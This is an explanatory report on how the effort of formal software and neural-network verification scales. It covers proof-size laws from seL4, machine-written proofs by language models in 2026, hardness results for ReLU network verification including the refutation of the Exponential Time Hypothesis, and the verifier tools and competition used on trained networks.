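The total cost of one project does not show how cost changes with size. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) instead compared the *lemmas* within large proofs, which are intermediate statements that each have their own proof. They collected 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and the two largest software proofs in a public archive. For each lemma, they counted the distinct definitions in its statement and the lines needed to prove it. Proof length grew with the square of the number of definitions, so a lemma with twice as many definitions needed about four times as many lines.

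The same group's other studies connect this result to effort. *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, Trustworthy Systems' summary of its work, lists a strong linear relationship between lines of proof and effort across nine projects. Klein and colleagues also found a linear relationship between the size of the specification for each kernel request and the size of the code that carries it out. Together, these results suggest that a program with a specification twice as large has about twice the code and takes about four times the work to prove.

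This supports the effort claim, since effort grows faster than size. But it grows much more slowly than Ferguson and Schneier's count of configurations, which grows as 2ⁿ, and at a rate closer to that of their count of interacting pairs. Heiser explains the quadratic growth similarly. To prove that a program always preserves some condition, one has to consider every piece of stored data the condition depends on and every piece of code that might change that data.

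The square law has several weaknesses, most of which Klein and colleagues acknowledge:

- In most of the projects, the relationship was much weaker until the researchers adjusted the size of each statement by ignoring definitions that its proof never used. This adjustment is easy only after the proof exists, and it partly ties the measure of the statement to the thing it is meant to predict.
- The multiplier varied widely between projects, so a new project cannot simply borrow it.
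- When Blanchette and colleagues examined about 200 entries in the public archive, the relationship held for only about 50. The best fits were mostly proofs about software.
- The law describes lemmas, not whole systems. If a bigger system only had more lemmas of the same size, the total cost would grow in proportion to the system. Nobody in the group had shown that the size of lemmas keeps pace with the size of the specification.

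No formula can predict how hard every program will be to prove correct. A programmer could write a short program whose correctness depends on Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state but took mathematicians centuries to prove.

### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Researchers often compare verification projects by lines of proof per line of code. Heiser objected to such a table in a peer-reviewed paper that he did not name. The table listed a ratio of 20 for seL4 and between 5 and 10 for four of the five other systems, which made it look as if verification had become several times more efficient.

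Heiser objects mainly that the ratio ignores what people proved. A weak specification for a function that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output is in increasing order and has the same length as the input. A function that ignores the numbers it is given and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, to the right length, meets it. A stronger specification adds that every number in the output must come from the input. This still permits a function that turns the list 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification must also require each number to appear as often in the output as in the input. The same sorting code can meet all three specifications, but each stronger one needs a longer proof, so a more thorough project looks less efficient.

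A ratio is also misleading if the two quantities aren't proportional. If proofs grow with the square of the specification, a small system will have a lower ratio than a large one even if both teams work equally well. Heiser therefore collected the sizes of the specifications, shown here in thousands of lines. People wrote the proof steps in the interactive projects, while in the automated ones a program called a solver searched for them with hints from people. The last column, calculated from Heiser's figures, divides proof size by the square of specification size.

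| System | Method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | Interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | Interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | Automated | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| "XXX" (anonymous) | Automated | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| "YYY" (anonymous) | Automated | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

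seL4 needed three times as much proof per line of code as SeKVM, but slightly less after allowing for the square law. CertiKOS needed far more than its short specification would suggest. Ironclad and YYY needed about a third as much as seL4, which fits the expectation that automation saves work. (Heiser estimated a fivefold saving from lines he drew on a graph, but he didn't claim that the lines predict anything.) XXX doesn't fit, perhaps because most of the work on such a small system is fixed overhead.

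Six systems, built by different teams to different specifications, are too few to confirm a square law, but they show that the choice of complexity measure can reverse a ranking. Heiser argues that the size of the specification matters more than the size of the code, which is the most useful idea in his comparison for understanding which kind of complexity makes assurance expensive.

### What splitting a system saves

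If the square law holds, dividing a system into modules should save a lot of work. Suppose the length V of a whole system's proof is proportional to S², where S is the size of its specification. If the system is divided into k independent modules, each with a specification of size S/k, each module's proof has length V/k², and the k proofs together have length k × V/k² = V/k. A system of seL4's size with seven independent modules would need about 24,000 lines of proof instead of 165,000.

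Heiser calls this calculation vastly oversimplified. The modules' specifications will add up to more than S, because each must also cover what its module requires from the others. Somebody also has to prove that the modules together do what the whole system should.

Bellovin's formula from the first section includes a term for such connections, which limits how far dividing a system into modules reduces the work. If each of k modules has an interface of size ε, the total work is S²/k + (kε)², where S is the size of the specification. With a specification of 4,900 lines and 50 lines per interface, the total is lowest at 17 modules, where it is about an eleventh of the work for the undivided system. With 50 modules, it rises to more than a quarter, because most of the work is then in the connections.

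The proofs of separate modules also have to be compatible. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an essay from the verification company Galois, says that proofs rarely combine across different proof assistants and frameworks. Dozens of incompatible formal definitions of the C language are in use, so two teams can each verify half of a system and still be unable to combine their proofs.

Heiser doubts that splitting the kernel would have made seL4 much cheaper to verify. He jokingly defines a microkernel as "the black gunk that's left when you pull all the easy bits out". Almost everything in it connects to almost everything else, and much of the proof effort went into conditions that the whole kernel must preserve at all times. In his experience, every supposedly simpler or more modular equivalent gives up some generality or speed. When the trusted component is kept small, the few thousand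 lines that remain may therefore be the hardest to divide.

File systems are easier to divide into parts. Heiser's group built BilbyFS in Cogent, a language that automatically produces C code along with a proof that the C code matches the Cogent source. Verifying two of its functions, totalling 500 lines of code, took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser credits both the language and the modular design, but warns that the sample is small. The result also fits the square law poorly. If effort grew with the square of size even for small programs, 500 lines should have taken about a seventeenth as much effort per line as 8,500, even without a better language or design. Effort per line actually fell by a little over half. Fixed overhead probably matters a great deal for small programs, so the square law at best describes large ones.

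### Proofs written by machines

All the costs above come from projects in which people wrote the proofs or closely guided a solver. In 2026, language models began to do most of this work. In October, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem announced the largest such project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

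The project started from *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs them on widely used open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes arbitrary data to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic restated what each test checks as a mathematical property. For every input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check programmers write into their code). Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

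Each of the 239 proofs covers every possible input. A 64 MB file contains about half a billion bits, so there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, and a fuzz test can try only a tiny share of them. Anderson's panel had hoped for proofs of this kind, though hardly on this scale.

The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point, more than four times the length of the hand-written proof of seL4. At the seL4 group's pace, 180 million lines would have taken 12,000 person-years, but the whole project took a few weeks. The comparison exaggerates the gain, because there is little need to keep machine-written proofs short, and proofs about compiled code must deal with many small instructions. Even so, a line of proof clearly takes far less time to produce than it used to.

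The guarantee is much narrower than the one for seL4. A library that decoded a file completely wrongly would still pass if it exited without crashing. The proofs cover only the specified entry points, so a program that uses the library in another way may still crash it. They also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors. Most of the world's desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering a whole x86 program running on Linux, so the restriction to RISC-V is unlikely to last.

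According to EconoTimes, the materials that Anthropic is publishing include specifications for programs that Claude could not prove. These failures would be evidence that complexity limits what can be proved, at least for the models of 2026, if the programs were mostly the complicated ones, but not if the proofs failed for unrelated reasons, such as an unusual programming style.

Other projects aimed to prove stronger properties. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used a team of AI agents to verify the software library behind Signal, an encrypted messaging system. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The properties they proved include forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. These proofs concern the software's purpose, as the seL4 security proofs do, and they apply to its unmodified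 code.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) worked on a much bigger program, the one that runs almost all Python code. Their agents rewrote its functions one at a time in Lean, tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved properties of the copy. After 613,318 lines, a reviewing agent had accepted 4,071 functions, and the work covered 16% of the program. Coverage reached 35% for the built-in types but only 10% for the core of the interpreter. The core may be harder, or the agents may have spent less time on it. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

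### What people still have to judge

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is worth proving. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing what to model. Its example is a run in which Claude translated some of Anthropic's own software into Lean and produced 16 fixes for real bugs from a couple of short prompts. But if a model writes the code's mathematical description, the specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding may affect all three, and the checker will still accept the result.

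The Signal project's 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people still have to judge and trust. That is equal to only 0.4% of the proof's length, but it is five times as long as seL4's abstract specification. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the provers then had to work from the approved version. No-crash proofs leave less to review because one short property covers all 239 entry points, but somebody still has to trust the models of RISC-V and Linux.

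An independent test suggests where risk remains in verified code. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes asking Claude to find bugs in a Lean library for reading compressed files. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzz tests in parallel overnight. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. Claude found two bugs, both in code the proofs did not cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

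Theorem hopes to automate part of the work on specifications too. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a program in Rocq and generates the statement that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. Reviewers can then check the tool once instead of every statement it produces. The company argues that this approach extends to complex software, because many new features only rearrange what existing ones do. The approach works when an existing program already defines what "correct" means. The first version of a program has no such reference, and neither does a requirement that nobody has managed to state.

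### Unit price and growth rate

Cheap machine labor lowers the price of each line of proof, but it does not determine how fast the number of lines grows as programs get more complex. Suppose machines make every line a hundred times cheaper and the budget stays the same. If the cost of a proof is proportional to the program's size, people can verify programs a hundred times as large. If cost grows with the square of size, the programs can be only ten times as large. If cost doubles with every added unit of size, they can be less than seven units larger.

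The totals from 2026 do not show which of these cases applies to machine-written proofs. Anthropic's 180 million lines are the sum of 239 separate proofs, and total effort grows in proportion to the number of separate proofs, however steeply the effort for each one rises with its complexity. The project is close to Heiser's ideal of independent modules. Measuring how effort grows with complexity would require comparing simple and complicated programs proved under the same specification, using the same model.

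The Signal proof allows a crude check of the square law. With seL4's multiplier, the law predicts about 4.6 million lines of proof for a 26,000-line specification, and the agents wrote 6.5 million. The match could easily be luck, because the 26,000 lines include the processor model, which seL4's 4,900 lines do not, and the two projects used different proof assistants.

Generating and checking proofs by computer also has scaling problems. One common method uses a program to turn code and its specification into a list of statements to prove. The Lean project says in slides from June 2026 (Lean, 2026) that this method "has not scaled so far" inside proof assistants, including Rocq and Lean. Langley writes that sufficiently complicated proofs can make a checker use vast amounts of memory. Writing proofs faster will not fix either problem by itself, though better software may.

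Language models have nevertheless made it feasible to verify more complex software by reducing the labor involved. In April 2025, Heiser gave automated provers almost no chance of verifying anything as complex as seL4 any time soon, but he was thinking of solvers like the one used for Ironclad, not language models that write proofs for a proof assistant. A year and a half later, language models had verified the code of a major messaging protocol. They have also reduced the work that long proofs require. Klein and colleagues had used Fermat's Last Theorem to warn that short statements can have enormous proofs. Claude turned the known proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

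For software, the record suggests that proof effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, though more slowly where a system divides cleanly, and that the cost per line is falling fast. The specification for a neural network's robustness is very short, so by Heiser's measure robustness should take little effort to verify. But the network's units are densely connected, like the parts of seL4, and in the worst case a complete verifier's work may double with each unstable unit.

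## What complexity theory says about verifying networks

Splitting unstable units into cases is only one way to verify a network, and a cleverer method might avoid most of that work. Computational complexity theory studies the best that any method could do. It measures how the time needed to answer the hardest questions of each size grows as the questions get larger. Theorists count a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as the square or cube.

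### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

An exact verifier must decide whether any permitted input makes the network give a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the evidence is the bad input, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

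Katz and colleagues showed the hardness by translating a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". One such clause is (x1 or not x2 or x3). The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let the variables be the network's inputs. The clause then becomes

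1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3).

If x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, all three parts of the clause are false, so the ReLU unit outputs 1 and the expression equals 0. For any other choice of zeros and ones, at least one part is true, so the unit outputs 0 and the expression equals 1. Adding up the expressions for all the clauses gives the number of true clauses.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, which breaks the encoding. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true whatever the formula. The network therefore needs a penalty for values in between. Katz and colleagues included one, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it failed to exclude any value between 0 and 1, and they repaired it. A version of their repair uses two units per variable:

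ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5).

This rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Between 0 and 1, it is zero only at the two ends.

The network's score is the sum of the clause expressions minus the sum of the penalties. With c clauses, the score cannot exceed c, and it reaches c only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The network for a formula with v variables and c clauses needs c + 2v ReLU units, all in a single hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output), so four variables and three clauses need 11 units.

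Deciding whether the score can reach c is a robustness question of the kind defined in the first section. Suppose the network outputs "B" when the score reaches c and "A" otherwise. With every input at 0.5, the penalties lower the score to c − v/2, so the output is "A". Every permitted input lies within a radius of 0.5 of this point, so the network is robust there exactly when no choice of values satisfies the formula. A complete verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

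Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem is in NP. A bad input is a list of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues had not ruled out that every bad input needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which units are active as the evidence. Once this activation pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find a bad input of reasonable length if the pattern allows one.

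Evidence that a property is true may be much longer than evidence that it is false. Most theorists believe that some problems in NP have no short evidence for the answer "no". If so, then in any proof format that a computer can check quickly, the shortest proofs of robustness for some networks grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Assurance requires evidence that others can check, so such long proofs would limit assurance no matter how fast the verifier is.

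### Which quantity carries the hardness

The encoding needs only one hidden layer, so exact verification is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) for sparse networks in which each unit has at most two inputs. It also stays NP-hard when every weight is one of three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

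If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, a network can be verified in polynomial time by Sälzer and Lange's argument, because a verifier can try every pattern of active and inactive units and solve a linear problem for each. The network's linear parts could then have any number of parameters without making verification hard in this sense.

Many patterns of activity may also be impossible, depending on the number of inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 units, each unit switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Three hundred lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions, and the network is linear within each, so a verifier has at most that many cases to check instead of 2³⁰⁰. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) extends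 this enumeration to deeper networks. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each, the number of regions is at most roughly n to the power h × d. For the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, that bound is about 10⁵¹. It is far below 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, but still too many regions to check one by one.

The number of inputs, d, is in the exponent here, which makes the method useless for images. A better method might keep d out of the exponent of the network's size. For a question of size 1,000 with ten inputs, a running time of 2^d × size³ would mean about 10¹² steps, while size^d would mean 10³⁰. Theorists call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* if it has a method whose running time depends on a power of the size that does not grow with d.

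Froese and colleagues showed that such a method probably does not exist. They started from a problem about graphs, which are sets of nodes with links between some of them. Each node has one of k colors, and the problem is to decide whether k nodes, one of each color, are all linked to each other. Their network has one input per color, whose value selects a node of that color. The nodes have numbers from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which every pair has a different sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies the pair of nodes. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a fully linked group exists, and at least 1 lower otherwise.

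Unlike the 3-SAT encoding, which needs one input per variable, this network has only k inputs however large the graph is. A fixed-parameter method for verification would therefore give one for the graph problem. The graph problem is *W[1]-hard*, which means that a fixed-parameter method for it would give one for every problem in a large class called W[1]. Theorists consider this nearly as unlikely as a fast method for all of NP.

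Limiting the number of inputs does not make verification easy if the number of layers can grow. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network's output ever exceeds zero is NP-hard even with a single input. With one input and one hidden layer, the same problem is easy, because n units cut a line into at most n + 1 pieces. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, enumerating the pieces takes polynomial time however wide the layers are. The problem is therefore hard when a network can have many ReLU units and either many inputs or many layers.

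### Adding noise to the weights

The penalty in the 3-SAT network is zero only at exactly 0 and 1, which suggests that hard networks depend on precise numerical coincidences. If so, a little random noise in the weights might make them easy to verify. Theorists test such ideas with *smoothed analysis*. An adversary chooses a problem, random noise changes each number in it, and the theorist averages the running time over the noise. Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method, the standard way to solve linear problems and the basis of Reluplex, is fast in practice despite slow worst cases.

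Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that noise does not make verification fast in the same way. No complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomized methods can solve every NP problem quickly, which few theorists expect. The result covers networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005.

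In the simple encoding above, if the best choice of values leaves one clause false, the score falls only 1 short of c, and noise in thousands of units can add up to more than that. Soltanalian's proof therefore uses a theorem by Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which at most 90% can be. In Soltanalian's network, which has four units per clause, the highest possible scores in the two cases differ by at least m/30, where m is the number of clauses. The combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but more slowly than this gap. With 64 clauses, the chance that noise changes the correct answer is less than 1 in 2,900, and shrinks exponentially as m grows.

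The bounds in the proof stop working at about twice this noise level. Exact verification of networks with much more noise could still be easy on average.

### Running one network many times

Many systems run a network repeatedly. A controller, for instance, reads a machine's state, acts, and then reads the resulting state. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied ReLU networks with at most four units per layer, whose four outputs become their next four inputs. They asked whether any permitted starting point ever leads into a forbidden region.

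They proved that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The simulation stores the tape in numbers written in base 4, using the digit 1 for each 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for each 1. This leaves a wide gap between numbers that begin with 1 and numbers that begin with 3. Without a gap, the network could not read a digit, because a ReLU network's output cannot jump from one value to another. Most starting points do not encode a valid tape, and the network's fourth number flags any that turn out to be invalid.

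The difficulty of verification then depends on how the question limits the number of steps:

| Limit on layers or steps | Difficulty at four units per layer |
|---|---|
| A fixed total number of layers | Polynomial time |
| One pass through a network of any depth, or a number of steps written as tally marks | NP-complete |
| A number of steps written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

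The first row follows from Sälzer and Lange's result, since a fixed number of narrow layers contains a fixed number of units. The notation for the number of steps matters because writing a million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits, so a short question in binary can cover an enormous number of steps. *NEXP* is like NP, except that checking the evidence may take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time method, even without an assumption such as P ≠ NP. *Undecidable* means that no method can answer every question correctly, however long it runs.

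Bournez and colleagues conclude that certification gets harder with depth or the number of steps, and not with width. This is true of their narrow networks, but Froese and colleagues' graph encoding shows that width also makes verification hard when there are many inputs. The undecidability result assumes numbers with unlimited digits. A real computer rounds its numbers, so a network running in a loop has a finite, though vast, number of possible states. The question is therefore decidable in principle.

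### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Because exact verification is NP-complete, it probably takes more than polynomial time, but NP-completeness doesn't determine how much more. Both n^(log₂ n) and 2ⁿ grow faster than any polynomial, but at n = 100 the first is about 2 × 10¹³ and the second is about 10³⁰. For sharper estimates, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that for some fixed number a > 0, no method can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in about 2^(an) steps.

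Under ETH, a complete verifier would need time exponential in the number of ReLU units. This is because the hardest 3-SAT formulas need only a fixed number of clauses per variable, so the encoding with c + 2v units turns them into networks whose size is proportional to v. Froese and colleagues also used ETH to show that enumerating regions is essentially the best possible method, because the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs or, with the inputs fixed, to the number of layers.

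In October 2026, AI models refuted ETH. OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had found a method for solving 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier without human input. Both companies formalized their results in Lean. Neither method runs in polynomial time, so P ≠ NP remains a conjecture.

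The refutation affects only the results that assumed ETH:

| Result about exact verification | Unproved assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No method runs in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No fixed-parameter method exists for the number of inputs | Problems in W[1] are not all fixed-parameter tractable | Stands |
| Small noise in the weights does not make every network easy | Randomized methods cannot solve all NP problems quickly | Stands |
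| With repeated passes, the problem is NEXP-complete or undecidable | None | Stands |
| Time must grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units | ETH | Has lost its support |
| Enumerating regions is essentially the best method | ETH | Has lost its support |

The proofs of NP-completeness and W[1]-hardness do not use ETH. ETH implies the assumption in the second row, FPT ≠ W[1], but that assumption can still be true even though ETH is false. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) derives lower bounds from that assumption instead of ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes another replacement, a weaker hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt published in 1990.

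A verification method with a running time of n^√d would take about 10²⁵ steps for a layer of 300 units and 100 inputs, compared with about 10²⁴⁸ for n^d. ETH ruled out such a method, but W[1]-hardness does not. The refutation of ETH therefore removes the argument against the method, though it does not provide the method itself.

Some statements about verification were too strong even before October. For example, *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states that for some networks, any complete verifier must take time exponential in the number of ReLU units. Since the verification problem is in NP, proving this unconditionally would also prove P ≠ NP. The statement therefore needs an extra assumption, and ETH can no longer serve as that assumption.

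A faster method for 3-SAT does not necessarily give a faster verifier. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) explains that the speedup carries over to another problem when translating that problem into 3-SAT produces a formula that grows only in proportion to the quantity of interest. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes graph problems for which the natural translation multiplies the number of variables by log n, which is enough to erase the speedup. A natural translation of a neural network would need variables for the binary digits of every number in the calculation, so the speedup probably does not carry over to verification in general.

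Even for 3-SAT, the gain is only theoretical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the method's two versions tries every possible choice of values unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the method is an exhaustive search on any formula a computer could hold, and it will not make any verifier in use faster.

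### Comparison with software

Ordinary programs are harder to verify than single-pass networks in the worst case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will stop, and the same is true of whether it will crash. A single pass through a finite ReLU network always stops, and a verifier can settle any question about it by checking every pattern of activity. The ceiling claim is therefore false in principle for these networks, though a proof may take far too long to be practical.

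Loops account for this difference. A ReLU network is a program with one branch per unit and no loops. Other loop-free programs that branch on linear conditions are just as hard to verify exactly, and a network running in a loop can be as hard to verify as any program. Neural networks are therefore no harder to verify than other programs of the same form.

The undecidability of software verification also did not prevent the proof of seL4. Its engineers needed a proof for one kernel, which they designed themselves, not a method for every program. Similarly, NP-completeness does not rule out verifying a particular network. But if verifying some family of networks takes exponential time, the work required will grow far more steeply than the square law found for software proofs.

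### Why trained networks may be easier

A worst-case result describes the hardest network of each size, and the proofs above construct such networks from logic formulas and graphs. Training may rarely or never produce networks with such structures. Katz and colleagues noted that solvers for other NP-complete problems often do well in practice. In their experiments, Reluplex could ignore or discard many of the ReLU units, which made the search space at least ten times smaller.

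The difficulty also depends on the region of inputs, as it did for the two-unit network in the first section. A robustness query on the 3-SAT network with every input at 0.2 and a radius of 0.05 keeps each variable between 0.15 and 0.25, and each negated variable between 0.75 and 0.85. If a clause contains no negations, its three parts add up to at most 0.75, so its unit is always active. With at least one negation, they add up to at least 1.05, so the unit is always inactive. The penalty units do not switch either, so no unit is unstable and the verifier has a single linear problem to solve, even if the formula is extremely hard. Small radii can make trained networks easier to verify for the same reason, but they also give weaker guarantees.

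Parameter counts are a poor guide to worst-case difficulty, because by the encoding above even a network with a few thousand parameters can represent a difficult logic puzzle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a benchmark called SAT ReLU, meant to test verifiers, whose networks have 100 to 35,000 parameters. The same competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

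None of this proves that trained networks are easy to verify. Soltanalian's theorem removes one general reason to expect that they are, by showing that small random differences in the weights are not enough to make verification easy. But Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The worst case matters most when the supplier of a network is untrustworthy. The supplier could choose a puzzle with a secret solution and build a network that misbehaves only on the input that encodes the solution. Testing would almost certainly miss that input, and a complete verifier might not finish in time to find it.

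## How large a network verifiers can handle

Worst-case theory doesn't settle how hard trained networks are to verify, so the best evidence is what verifiers have proved. The leading tools combine *bound propagation* with *branch and bound*. Bound propagation works out, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take. When those ranges are too loose to give an answer, branch and bound splits the problem into cases.

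### Bounds and cases on a small example

Suppose a verifier has to prove that f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) never exceeds 1.5 for x between −1 and 1.

The simplest kind of bound propagation uses intervals. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does the first unit's output. The second unit's output lies between 0 and 1. This gives f an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2, which is too loose to prove the property because, as in the first section's example, the two extremes never occur together.

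A verifier can then split the problem. Only the second unit is unstable, because x + 1 is never negative in this range, so there are two cases:

- For x ≤ 0, the second unit outputs 0 and f = x + 1, which is at most 1.
- For x ≥ 0, both units are active and f = (x + 1) − x = 1.

The bound is 1 in both cases, which proves the property. In the second case, though, the verifier must keep the formulas and cancel the two x's. With intervals alone, the first unit is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the bound is still 2 after the split.

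A network with u unstable units may have 2^u cases, but verifiers avoid most of them by computing a bound for each partial case and splitting that case only if the bound fails. If 30 units are unstable but the bounds always succeed after ten splits, the verifier ends up with about a thousand cases instead of a billion.

A verifier can split the range of each input instead of splitting the units. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts divides the input space into 100,000 boxes, which is a manageable number. But halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small color image gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, regardless of how many parameters they have.

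### Linear bounds and α,β-CROWN

Better verifiers replace each unstable unit with two straight lines, one that its output never exceeds and one that its output never falls below. For ReLU(x) between −1 and 1, the line αx works as a lower bound for any slope α from 0 to 1. Because f subtracts the second unit, an upper bound on f needs this lower line:

f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2 − α. With α = 0, the bound is 2, which is no better than the interval bound. Any slope of at least 0.5 proves the property without splitting, and α = 1 gives the true maximum of 1.

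A real network may have thousands of unstable units, each with its own slope, and the best slope for one depends on the others. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led at the University of Illinois, adjusts all the slopes (the α in its name) together by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method similar to the one used to train networks.

The verifier uses β to add a split's condition to the bound. In a deep network, a condition such as "this unit is inactive" does not usually correspond to a simple range of inputs, so the verifier cannot just shorten the range as it did in the small example. In that example, when x ≤ 0, f equals x + 1, which has a maximum of 2 over the full range from −1 to 1. But −x is never negative when x ≤ 0, so adding −βx to an upper bound keeps it valid in this case for any β ≥ 0. The bound becomes x + 1 − βx, and with β = 1 it equals 1 over the full range. The verifier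 tunes the β's in the same way as the α's.

This is all multiplication and addition, which graphics processors (GPUs) perform in huge numbers at once, so α,β-CROWN can bound many cases in parallel. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds, and uses a conventional optimization solver for some smaller networks.

### From days to seconds on ACAS Xu

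Progress is clearest on the 45 collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. Each has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on a single network each, for a total of 186 tasks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

These tasks are now a standard part of VNN-COMP, an annual verifier competition that began in 2020. The organizers allow 116 seconds for each task, and in 2025 three tools solved all 186. One of them, nnenum, ran on a machine with no GPU, so better methods must account for much of the gain. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists times of around two seconds for α,β-CROWN on many of the tasks.

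### What the competition measures

In VNN-COMP, an *instance* is one network, one property and one time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances, whose time limits normally add up to at most six hours. The organizers run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time, crashes or reaches no verdict. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, so every benchmark counts equally. Benchmarks go into the regular track if at least half of the entrants vote for them, and into the extended track if fewer do.

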